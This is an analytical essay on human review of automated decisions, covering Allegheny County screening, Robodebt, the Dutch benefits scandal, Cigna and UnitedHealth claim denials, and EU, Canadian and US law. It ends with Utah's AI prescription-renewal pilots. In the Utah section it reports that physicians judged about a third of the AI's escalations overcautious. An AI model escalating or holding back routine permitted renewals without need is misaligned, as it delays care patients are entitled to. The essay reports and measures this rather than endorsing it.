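In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers at a child-protection hotline decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them an advisory tool that used public records to score most calls from 1 to 20. The score reflected the predicted chance that a child would later be removed from home or be the subject of another call. If the predicted risk of removal was in the top range, the screen showed "mandatory screen-in", and a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

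In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used a software fault to test whether workers could tell when the score was wrong. Some database queries had returned zeros instead of the real figures, so the model calculated scores from incorrect information. The county had kept the scores that workers saw, and the researchers recalculated them from the corrected records, so they had both the displayed score and the correct score for every call. If workers had followed the displayed score blindly, calls with the same displayed score would have led to investigations equally often, whatever the correct score was.

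Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. They investigated 66% of all calls marked "mandatory", but 57% of those marked only because of the fault. The 66% includes the faulty ones, so the gap in investigation rates between correctly and incorrectly marked calls was somewhat larger than nine points.

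The workers took some account of the software. The county investigated about 45% of calls both before and after the software was introduced, presumably because it had the same number of investigators. But the share investigated among calls that deserved the "mandatory" mark rose from 58% to 71%. The share of investigations after which the county offered services or found an existing open case also rose, from 37% to 44%. That is consistent with better choices about whom to investigate, though other changes during the period could have contributed.

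The workers did much better than people in the laboratory experiments on complacency, and the type of error probably explains a good part of the difference. The fault gave the model wrong facts about a family's history, but the worker could look up the correct ones in the same records. She had also heard the call, which was not an input to the model. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that the staff had learned to judge cases before the software existed. A new employee who had always worked with a score might do worse.

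The study is therefore strong evidence that reviewers can catch errors in a model's *inputs* if they have independent access to the facts. It provides less evidence about errors that a model makes with correct inputs. The study counts a score as wrong if it differs from the one the model should have produced, but that score could itself be a poor prediction for a particular child. The researchers' one check on this was to compare investigated calls with displayed scores of 11 to 15. The county opened a case for more than half of those with an underestimated score and 15% of the rest. The same comparison is impossible for calls that workers did not investigate.

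Dismissing a call without investigating can leave a child in danger, while a needless investigation puts a family through a frightening visit from the authorities. Even after the county adopted the software, 56% of investigations led to neither a new case nor a link to an existing one. Because both errors are serious, the county could not safely automate either outcome, which is a good reason to use AI that advises a human decision-maker.

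The system also put some pressure on the reviewer, since overriding a high score took an extra approval. Workers and supervisors still left a third of the "mandatory" cases uninvestigated, so the name was misleading because people were really making the decision.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which was meant to recover overpaid welfare benefits, automated adverse decisions against recipients. It went wrong without using machine learning. Recipients had to report their income every fortnight, while the tax office held annual figures from employers. Information Age reports that the government looked for overpayments by averaging the annual income across the year.

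Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then loses her job and spends the other half on benefits, correctly reporting no income. Averaging her annual income of A$26,000 over 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have concealed A$13,000 while on benefits. Averaging works for people with steady earnings, but many people claim benefits because their earnings have stopped or vary.

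The department notified people of a discrepancy and invited them to confirm or update their income. If someone didn't respond, or couldn't find payslips that might be several years old, the system could use the average and raise a debt. The person accused therefore had to resolve the exceptions, with less information and fewer resources than the department. At the clinic that clears mammograms automatically, by contrast, a doctor looks at a suspicious scan before anything adverse happens to the patient.

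By Christmas 2016 the government was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ, an Australian law journal. Automation had removed the limit on volume but had not improved the evidence. If officers had spent 20 minutes checking each notice, the work would have occupied about 180 full-time staff. Needing that many staff would at least have forced someone to ask whether the discrepancies were worth pursuing.

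*Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the 2023 report of a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, found that averaging was neither accurate nor lawful. The commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted by Prime Minister Albanese in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). It heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. When the Federal Court approved a class-action settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion across about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each on average. By then the government had cancelled every debt that relied wholly or partly on averaging, according to a summary of the inquiry by APRA (2024), the Australian financial regulator.

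A clerk who applied the same formula would have produced the same false debts, but more slowly. Human review could have helped if the reviewer had been free to reject the average and had been required to obtain the real fortnightly figures before raising a debt. The department could then have reasonably used the comparison of annual incomes to clear people. If the average matched what someone had reported, the department could have closed the file, and if not, an officer could have investigated.

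Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that Robodebt also continued until 2019 despite plenty of warnings, including several inquiries and many tribunal decisions against averaging. An appeals process can correct one person's debt while the software keeps making the same error for everyone else. To prevent this, somebody has to be responsible for changing or stopping the software when appeals reveal a fault.

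### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

Software can do great harm even when it only chooses whom officials examine. *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) describes a self-learning risk model that the Dutch tax authority, which also paid childcare benefits, began using in 2013. The model scored applications for the risk of error or fraud, and an official manually reviewed the highest-scoring ones. One factor in the score was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The official received no explanation of why a score was high.

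The Dutch childcare benefits system used automation with escalation, in a form that would usually be described as cautious because a person looked at every suspicious case. But officials could stop a family's payments while they investigated, and the repayment rules were so harsh that a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution could lead the authority to reclaim one or more years' benefits. Some families faced demands for tens of thousands of euros. A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the authorities had done the parents an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the following month.

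The risk score was responsible for only part of this. Many of the best-known cases began when investigators suspected a childminding agency and stopped the benefits of all its clients. The repayment rules would have been unjust even without software, but the score determined who would be exposed to them.

The way families are selected for review can produce a large disparity in recorded mistakes even if officials treat every file they review the same way. Suppose two groups each contain 10,000 families, and 10% of the families in each have made a minor paperwork mistake. If officials review 20% of one group and 4% of the other, they will find about 200 mistakes in the first group and 40 in the second. Someone who looked only at the totals would conclude that the first group was five times as careless. A model trained on those records, with unreviewed families counted as having made no mistakes,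 would reproduce that error and send still more of the first group for review.

The earlier threshold formula counted only the organization's cost for a review. That is acceptable when the person concerned hardly notices the review, as with a second look at a scan. When a review stops someone's income, the formula should also include the cost to that person. At the refund desk, counting a $20 cost to each customer whose refund is delayed would raise the automatic-approval threshold from about 6% to 31%, so the desk would escalate far fewer claims. It is often better to make the review less harmful, for example by continuing to pay until an official has found something wrong.

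### Cigna's claim denials

The US health insurer Cigna uses a system called PxDx to compare the treatment on a claim with the patient's diagnosis. If the combination is on Cigna's list of acceptable ones, the system can approve the claim automatically. If it isn't, a doctor employed by the company has to sign the denial. Like Canada's system, PxDx automates only approvals and leaves people responsible for refusals.

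Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) reported in ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* that, according to internal records, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours, compared with 15,000 hours at three minutes each.

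Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx is a simple sorting tool that doesn't use AI, that it speeds up payment for routine procedures, and that nobody goes without care because the review takes place after treatment. That timing limits the harm in most cases to an unexpected bill. But in 1.2 seconds the doctor couldn't have discovered that a patient had an unusual reason for needing the test, so the decision was effectively automatic, and its accuracy depended entirely on the list.

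An automatic denial isn't necessarily wrong. Some claims have a plainly incorrect code, and a doctor might add nothing by reading the file. But an insurer that considers a doctor's review unnecessary should disclose that software makes the decision, and should audit the software. A doctor's signature makes the denial look like a medical judgment, which may discourage patients from challenging it.

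Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed part of the case and allowed the rest to proceed.

### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The dispute at UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, concerns an advisory AI model called nH Predict. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth used it to estimate how long an older patient would need care in a nursing home or at home after leaving hospital. The company says that the estimate only guides care planning, and that staff make coverage decisions using the terms of the patient's plan and the criteria of Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans.

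The families of two patients who had died sued in Minnesota in November 2023, claiming that UnitedHealth had used the model in place of doctors' judgment. The health news site STAT reported the same week that managers had set a target for staff to keep patients' stays in rehabilitation within 3% of the model's estimate, then tightened it to 1%. If the 1% target applied to each patient, staff had less than five hours of leeway on a 20-day stay. If it applied to an employee's average, an extra day for one patient had to be offset by a shorter stay for another. Either way, a reviewer who noticed that an estimate was wrong could still have a strong reason to follow it.

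Incentives of this kind can turn an advisory tool into an automated decision-maker without any change to the software. In Allegheny County, staff needed permission to override a high score, but they got it often enough that a third of those cases were not investigated. An insurer could likewise publish how often its staff override the tool's estimate. If they almost never do, either the estimate is nearly perfect or they aren't free to disagree with it.

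A wrong decision at UnitedHealth could harm a patient far more than a wrong denial at Cigna usually does, because it came while the patient still needed care. The family then had to take the patient home too early or pay the nursing home themselves, allegedly more than $10,000 a month in one case. A successful appeal might come too late to help.

UnitedHealth denies the allegations and has said that the lawsuit has no merit. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims but let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. As in the Cigna case, the judge decided which claims could proceed and did not rule on whether the allegations were true. Both cases may have progressed since those early 2025 rulings.

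### How little appeals reveal about error rates

The UnitedHealth complaint alleges that nH Predict has a 90% error rate, because patients win about 90% of appeals. It also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. At those rates, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals, of which 180 would succeed. Those 180 denials were wrong, but nobody has checked the 99,800 that weren't appealed, so the true error rate could be anywhere between 0.2% and almost 100%. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make 90% too high, but many of them are too ill to appeal or don't know that they can.

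Independent doctors could measure the error rate to within about five percentage points by reading an audit sample of 400 denials in full. Tribunal records also couldn't show how many Robodebt debts were false, because the tribunals saw only the people who appealed. Their decisions did prove that income averaging could produce false debts.

Favourable records are also biased. Most public information about Canada's system comes from the department that runs it, and no inquiry with the power to demand documents has examined it as closely as the Royal Commission examined Robodebt. Allegheny looks good partly because the county disclosed its fault and let researchers study it, while an agency that hid such a fault would have left no record of it.

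### What separated the better systems from the worse

Differences among the six systems explain much of the harm. The table describes Cigna and UnitedHealth according to allegations that both companies dispute.

| System | Who or what issued adverse decisions | What the reviewer could use | What happened if the person did nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian visas | An officer | The whole application | An officer still decided |
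| Allegheny screening | A call worker | The call and the original records | A worker still decided |
| Robodebt | Software | Often there was no reviewer | The debt stood |
| Dutch benefits | An official, after a high risk score | The file, but no reason for the score | Benefits could stop and the authority could reclaim them |
| Cigna | A doctor, in batches | The software's result | The denial stood |
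| UnitedHealth | Staff with a target | The patient's records | Coverage ended |

Five of these systems were officially described as leaving the final decision to a person, so that description is a poor guide to which were safe. Whether reviewers had information independent of the software's result was a more useful guide. Allegheny's workers could compare the score with the records behind it, while Cigna's doctors reportedly saw only the result they were signing. An organization can check its own system by asking which records a reviewer would have to open to discover that the software was wrong, and how often reviewers open them.

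Reviewers' freedom to disagree with the AI matters as much, because a target of 1% leaves even a well-informed reviewer little room to act on what she knows. The override rate is easy to measure and hard to explain away, but a high rate doesn't prove that reviewers override the right cases.

The *default outcome* matters most for people who are ill, poor or unfamiliar with the system. In Canada and Allegheny, a case without a confident score waited for a person to look at it. Under Robodebt, the agency pursued the debt unless the person accused could disprove it, which left that person to resolve the agency's uncertainty. Automating only favourable outcomes avoids this, as long as waiting in the queue does not itself harm the people left there.

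## Legal requirements and public acceptance

An organization may not be allowed to use automation with escalation, even if it is cheaper and more accurate than AI that advises a human. Most of the relevant laws focus on refusals and other outcomes that can seriously harm someone, and do not restrict routine approvals.

### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Refusing a loan would usually have such an effect, while refusing an $85 refund probably wouldn't. The law allows these decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorizes them, or if the person has explicitly consented. When an organization relies on the contract or on consent, it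 must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

An organization can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve its AI's decisions as a formality. Guidelines from European data-protection authorities require the employee to have the authority and competence to change the decision. The EU Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about a woman who was refused a loan after the lender received her credit score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, even though the lender decides whether to grant the loan. Otherwise, only the lender would owe her an explanation, which it couldn't give but the agency could.

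A co-pilot design can therefore count as automated decision-making even if a person signs every case. The Court didn't say how closely the lender has to follow the score, but in the German case a low score led to refusal almost every time. If 99.5% of the refusals an AI recommends are correct, even a careful reviewer will follow about 99.5% of them, so her override rate will look much like that of a colleague who never opens a file. To show that she really decides, the organization would need other evidence, such as which records she opened or how many planted errors she caught.

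The UK has relaxed its version of the rule. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main data-protection changes took effect in February 2026, lets organizations automate most decisions that significantly affect people without relying on the old exceptions. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. Organizations must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved, so a token signature doesn't exempt a decision from these rules either.

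The European Commission proposed a smaller change in November 2025. It would reword Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed, and clarify that such a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. That would make automatic loan decisions easier to justify, but the European Parliament and the member states must first agree to the change.

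Having a person review decisions after they are made, instead of before, saves a lot of work but protects only people who complain. Suppose a lender automatically refuses 10,000 applicants, 500 of them wrongly. If 2% of those 500 contest the refusal and the reviewer is always right, she corrects 10 errors and 490 remain. The 2% is invented, but it is ten times the appeal rate alleged in the UnitedHealth lawsuit.

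### The EU AI Act and automation bias

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, including many used for credit scoring, hiring and public benefits. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, their own tendency to rely too much on the output.

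None of this requires a person to decide every case. A high-risk system could decide routine cases and escalate the rest if people can monitor it and intervene, although the GDPR might still forbid this for a particular decision. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it.

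Making people aware of automation bias does little to reduce it. In the simulator experiments, training about the bias didn't help people notice problems that the aid had missed. A provider that adds an on-screen warning may therefore satisfy part of Article 14 without making reviewers much better at finding errors.

These duties don't apply yet. In 2026, the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems used in areas such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

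### Rules that depend on the stakes

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which applies to federal agencies, sorts systems into four impact levels, from level I, where the effects are small, brief and reversible, to level IV, where they are very serious and irreversible. Software may make the final decision at levels I and II, but a person must make it at levels III and IV.

The directive considers both how harmful and how reversible a decision is, which fits the evidence better than a single rule for all decisions. But the agency fills in the questionnaire that determines the level, and the level applies to a whole system rather than to each case. The visa software's official rating of "moderate and reversible" corresponds to level II, so the directive alone wouldn't require an officer to be involved in those applications.

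Some American states instead restrict the automation of one outcome. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits health insurers from using AI alone to deny, delay or reduce care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. A physician or another qualified clinician must make that judgment. Insurers can still approve care automatically, so any insurer that wants to automate these decisions must use a form of one-sided automation.

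Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in July 2026, is more specific about the review. According to Knight's *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down*, a medical director must individually review each medical-necessity denial, use independent judgment and not rely solely on a recommendation from another source. Signing denials in batches without opening the files, as former Cigna employees described, would be hard to reconcile with that. Knight adds that most health plans can show that someone looked at a denial, but few can reproduce the data, rules and recommendation as they stood that day. Her article comes from a company that sells to health plans, but the point is sound, because a regulator can't test whether a doctor's judgment was independent without knowing what the doctor saw.

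These laws also change the insurer's costs. Suppose a doctor's review costs $50 and the doctor upholds half of the denials that the software proposes. Reviewing a claim then saves the insurer money on average only if the claim is worth more than $100, so the insurer does better to pay smaller claims without review. Patients with small claims gain, though the insurer may recover the cost through premiums.

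In September 2026 California enacted a law on firing decisions that AI makes alone. As with insurance denials, most of the harm from a wrong dismissal falls on the worker, and a later correction may not restore the job.

Singapore leaves more to the banks themselves. According to the Business Times column cited earlier, guidelines from the Monetary Authority of Singapore call for controls that match an institution's risk exposure and the scale and nature of its AI use. A separate framework covers how an AI agent's actions can be authorized, recorded and escalated. This approach lets a bank treat a large transfer to a new recipient differently from an internal update, but it also leaves the first assessment of the bank's risks to the bank itself.

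### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah has tried giving an AI more authority as evidence accumulates. State law normally reserves prescription renewals for licensed clinicians. A 2024 law lets Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy suspend such rules for a limited trial, and the state did so for Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law technically doesn't allow AI renewals either, but the Food and Drug Administration has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene.

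A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or label. The AI checks the prescription against a national pharmacy database, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in her health. If everything fits the guidelines, it recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. It must pass complex or contradictory cases to a physician, and the patient or the pharmacist can ask for a physician at any time.

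The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Physician's review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Phase 1 is a co-pilot design, and phase 3 automates decisions, with escalation and an audit of a sample of cases. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* gives the first threshold as 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase 2 as a check of only 10% of cases. The agreement requires neither this threshold nor this check, though the state can amend it in writing.

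The AI can't start a new prescription, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance. The company also left out injectable drugs. The original list still had 192 entries, from vitamins and ibuprofen to antidepressants and blood thinners, so the stakes vary a good deal. A late renewal can also do harm, as when someone runs out of a blood thinner, so refusing or escalating isn't always the safe choice.

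### What the pilot has shown

In May 2026, Utah published results from the first five months of its AI prescribing pilot. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, before approving the other 9%. They considered 31% of the escalations overcautious, or about 9% of all requests.

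A second physician reviewed the disputed renewals, and Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two physicians accepted the renewal in 97% of all cases. This figure is biased in the AI's favor because only renewals that the first physician questioned got a second opinion, so a second physician could turn a "no" into a "yes" but never the reverse. But the second physician overruled the first about two times in three, which suggests that some of the 9% reflects ordinary differences between doctors. A fair baseline would be how often two physicians disagree about renewals without AI.

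The physicians worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered, so they would have had trouble noticing a question it failed to ask. The state has begun an independent review. Neither report gives the number of cases, and Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small. After seven months the pilot was still in phase 1.

An earlier update, on the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page, covers roughly the first three months. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident, but a physician had approved every renewal, so the lack of incidents can't show how safe the AI would be alone. Doctronic's analysis rated the disagreements between the AI and physicians as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. Outside testers who tried to abuse the system found possible weaknesses. The office had no robust evidence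 of benefits yet.

The phases are short given how much authority the AI gains after them. If each patient makes one request and the AI recommends renewal for 72% of them, the first 250 patients provide 180 renewal recommendations. If none were harmful, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the rate of harmful renewals at about 1.7%. With still none after all 1,250 patients, the limit would be about 0.33%, which could still mean 330 harmful renewals in 100,000. In phase 3, if the AI issues 2,000 renewals a month and four of them (0.2%) are harmful, a monthly check of 100 to 200 renewals would take two and a half to five months, on average, to find the first harmful one.

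The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state in April to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that every refill is a clinical decision, because a patient who keeps renewing without an assessment can stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Doctronic in effect answers this in its proposal by saying that clinicians already renew many prescriptions without speaking to the patient. Both may be right. If so, it is more useful to compare the AI's questions with what a busy clinic does now than with a full consultation.

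The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), saying that the pilot already met the standard of care because a physician reviewed every refill, and that phase 2 would begin only after the AI had shown consistent safety. That answers the objection for phase 1, but the board was mostly concerned about later phases. The state and the board have since set up a joint working group.

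Utah has extended the method. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes an October pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health writes new prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels. A physician reviews prescriptions in advance for the first 100 patients and afterwards for the next 400, then reviews at least 10% a month. These drugs carry less risk than many on Doctronic's list, which may justify the shorter trial. This time the company met the licensing board first, and a physician the board chose will oversee the reviews. The state also removed two drugs from Doctronic's list. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes two other new pilots, one for refills and one for pelvic-floor exercise plans, which also begin with clinicians reviewing the AI's work.

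### Green's case against oversight mandates

Utah tests the AI before reducing review, but many laws only require a person to be involved and assume that the person will catch the errors. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 such policies and found that people are mostly unable to do the checking the policies expect of them. He also found that the policies make flawed systems look acceptable, because an agency can point to the human reviewer when critics object to the software.

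The second problem, Green argues, is that useless oversight does harm beyond wasting money. It lets an agency adopt software that it could not have defended without a human reviewer, and it shifts the blame for failures from the people who chose the system to the employee at the end of the process.

He proposes that agencies first justify using an algorithm at all, and then produce evidence that people can oversee it as the agency intends. The public or its representatives should be able to review the justification and the evidence before the system goes live. This would put the burden of proof on the agency rather than on the people the system harms.

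In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) warns of the same thing in recent American state laws and calls it "procedural theater". He adds that the damage can grow with time. In his research, people relied more and more on systems that gave them direct answers, and then had trouble noticing even obvious errors. An agency that tests its reviewers only once, at launch, could miss that decline.

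The evidence on attention supports much of Green's first claim, but the call workers in Allegheny County, who had the original records, often noticed wrong scores. Green's proposal allows for such exceptions, since an agency in that position could present its evidence.

### Accountability, contestability and the claim to be heard

Besides catching errors, one reason to involve a person is accountability, since someone should have to answer for a decision and software can't. But naming a person doesn't create accountability if that person had no real control over the decision. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system often absorbs the blame for its failures, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

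Utah's agreement with Doctronic does nearly the opposite. Each renewal names a clinician as prescriber, but the licensing division has promised not to discipline that clinician merely for lending a name to a renewal that relied on the AI, provided the clinician had no direct contact with the patient. This is fair to someone who made no decision, but it makes the name mean very little. The agreement preserves patients' right to sue the company, which seems a better party to hold responsible. TechTarget reports that the health-law scholar Michelle Mello nevertheless finds the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability for injuries. She also warns that a vendor may change an accepted system substantially without facing the same scrutiny again.

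*Contestability* means that a person can challenge a decision and have someone with authority reconsider it. Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue for such a right in American law in *The Right to Contest AI*. The right is compatible with automation because only disputed cases need a capable human reviewer. But to challenge a decision, a person needs to know the reasons for it. A phone company refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how her data had been used, and that a formula alone wouldn't be enough.

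A right to contest a decision also gives little protection if the harm happens before the appeal, as it can when an insurer stops paying for nursing-home care. For such decisions, either a person has to review the refusal before it takes effect, or the service has to continue during the appeal.

One argument for keeping a human decision-maker is that people have a claim to be heard. In *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022), the computer scientist Reuben Binns discusses individual justice, the ideal that an official should judge each case on its own facts rather than by its resemblance to earlier ones. A model can only generalize from the features it has, so someone whose circumstances no designer foresaw may need an official who can listen and make an exception. On this view, a hearing has value even if it doesn't raise average accuracy. However, officials with more discretion may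 also treat similar people differently.

Green could accept all three replies, because none of them justifies the kind of review he criticizes. A doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a denial hasn't heard the patient's case and can't explain the decision. The replies are much stronger for refusals than for approvals, since a customer who gets her refund has nothing to contest. They justify giving people a real hearing when a decision goes against them, but they don't justify having an employee confirm 700 routine payments a day.

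### Which decisions people will delegate

For *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues surveyed 289 American adults between April and July 2026. Each person considered one task from each of nine areas of life and said how much of the task an AI should do if it could do all of it. People were more willing to delegate tasks in communication and travel than in mental health, physical health and professional work. They wanted more automation if they trusted the AI more, had used AI for the task before or expected to save money. Privacy concerns made no measurable difference after the researchers accounted for other factors.

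Wheeler and colleagues conclude from the written answers that people often want the AI to do much of the work while they stay involved or keep the final say. The counts only partly support this. In 66% of the answers from people open to some automation, they asked for help or collaboration, and in 48% they asked the AI to carry out the task itself. Some asked for both. Explicit requests to keep approval, an override or the final decision appeared in only 8.8%. Some people may have taken that control for granted, but the figure isn't evidence that most users want to approve each step.

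Other surveys suggest that people are more cautious about AI. Wheeler and colleagues cite a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which most American adults wanted a greater say in how AI affects their lives, and half were more concerned than excited about AI. They also cite Shao and colleagues' study of 844 work tasks, in which workers most often preferred an equal partnership with AI. For nearly half the tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than experts considered technically necessary.

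These results are a poor basis for choosing between the designs. Wheeler's sample included only people who had used AI, the scenarios were hypothetical, and on average, fewer than 60 people judged each task. Most importantly, the survey was about people handing over *their own* tasks. Someone who would let an AI book her flight might object strongly to an airline's AI refusing her compensation, because she did not choose to have an AI decide that.

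People may also act differently from how they answer surveys. Experienced users of coding agents approve fewer steps by hand, and Doctronic's co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that repeat use was "off the charts". His customers chose the service, and some may have had no doctor nearby, so their repeat use doesn't show that patients in general prefer AI. Phase 2 of the Utah pilot should provide a better measure, because Doctronic will have to report how often patients who start with the AI ask for a physician instead.
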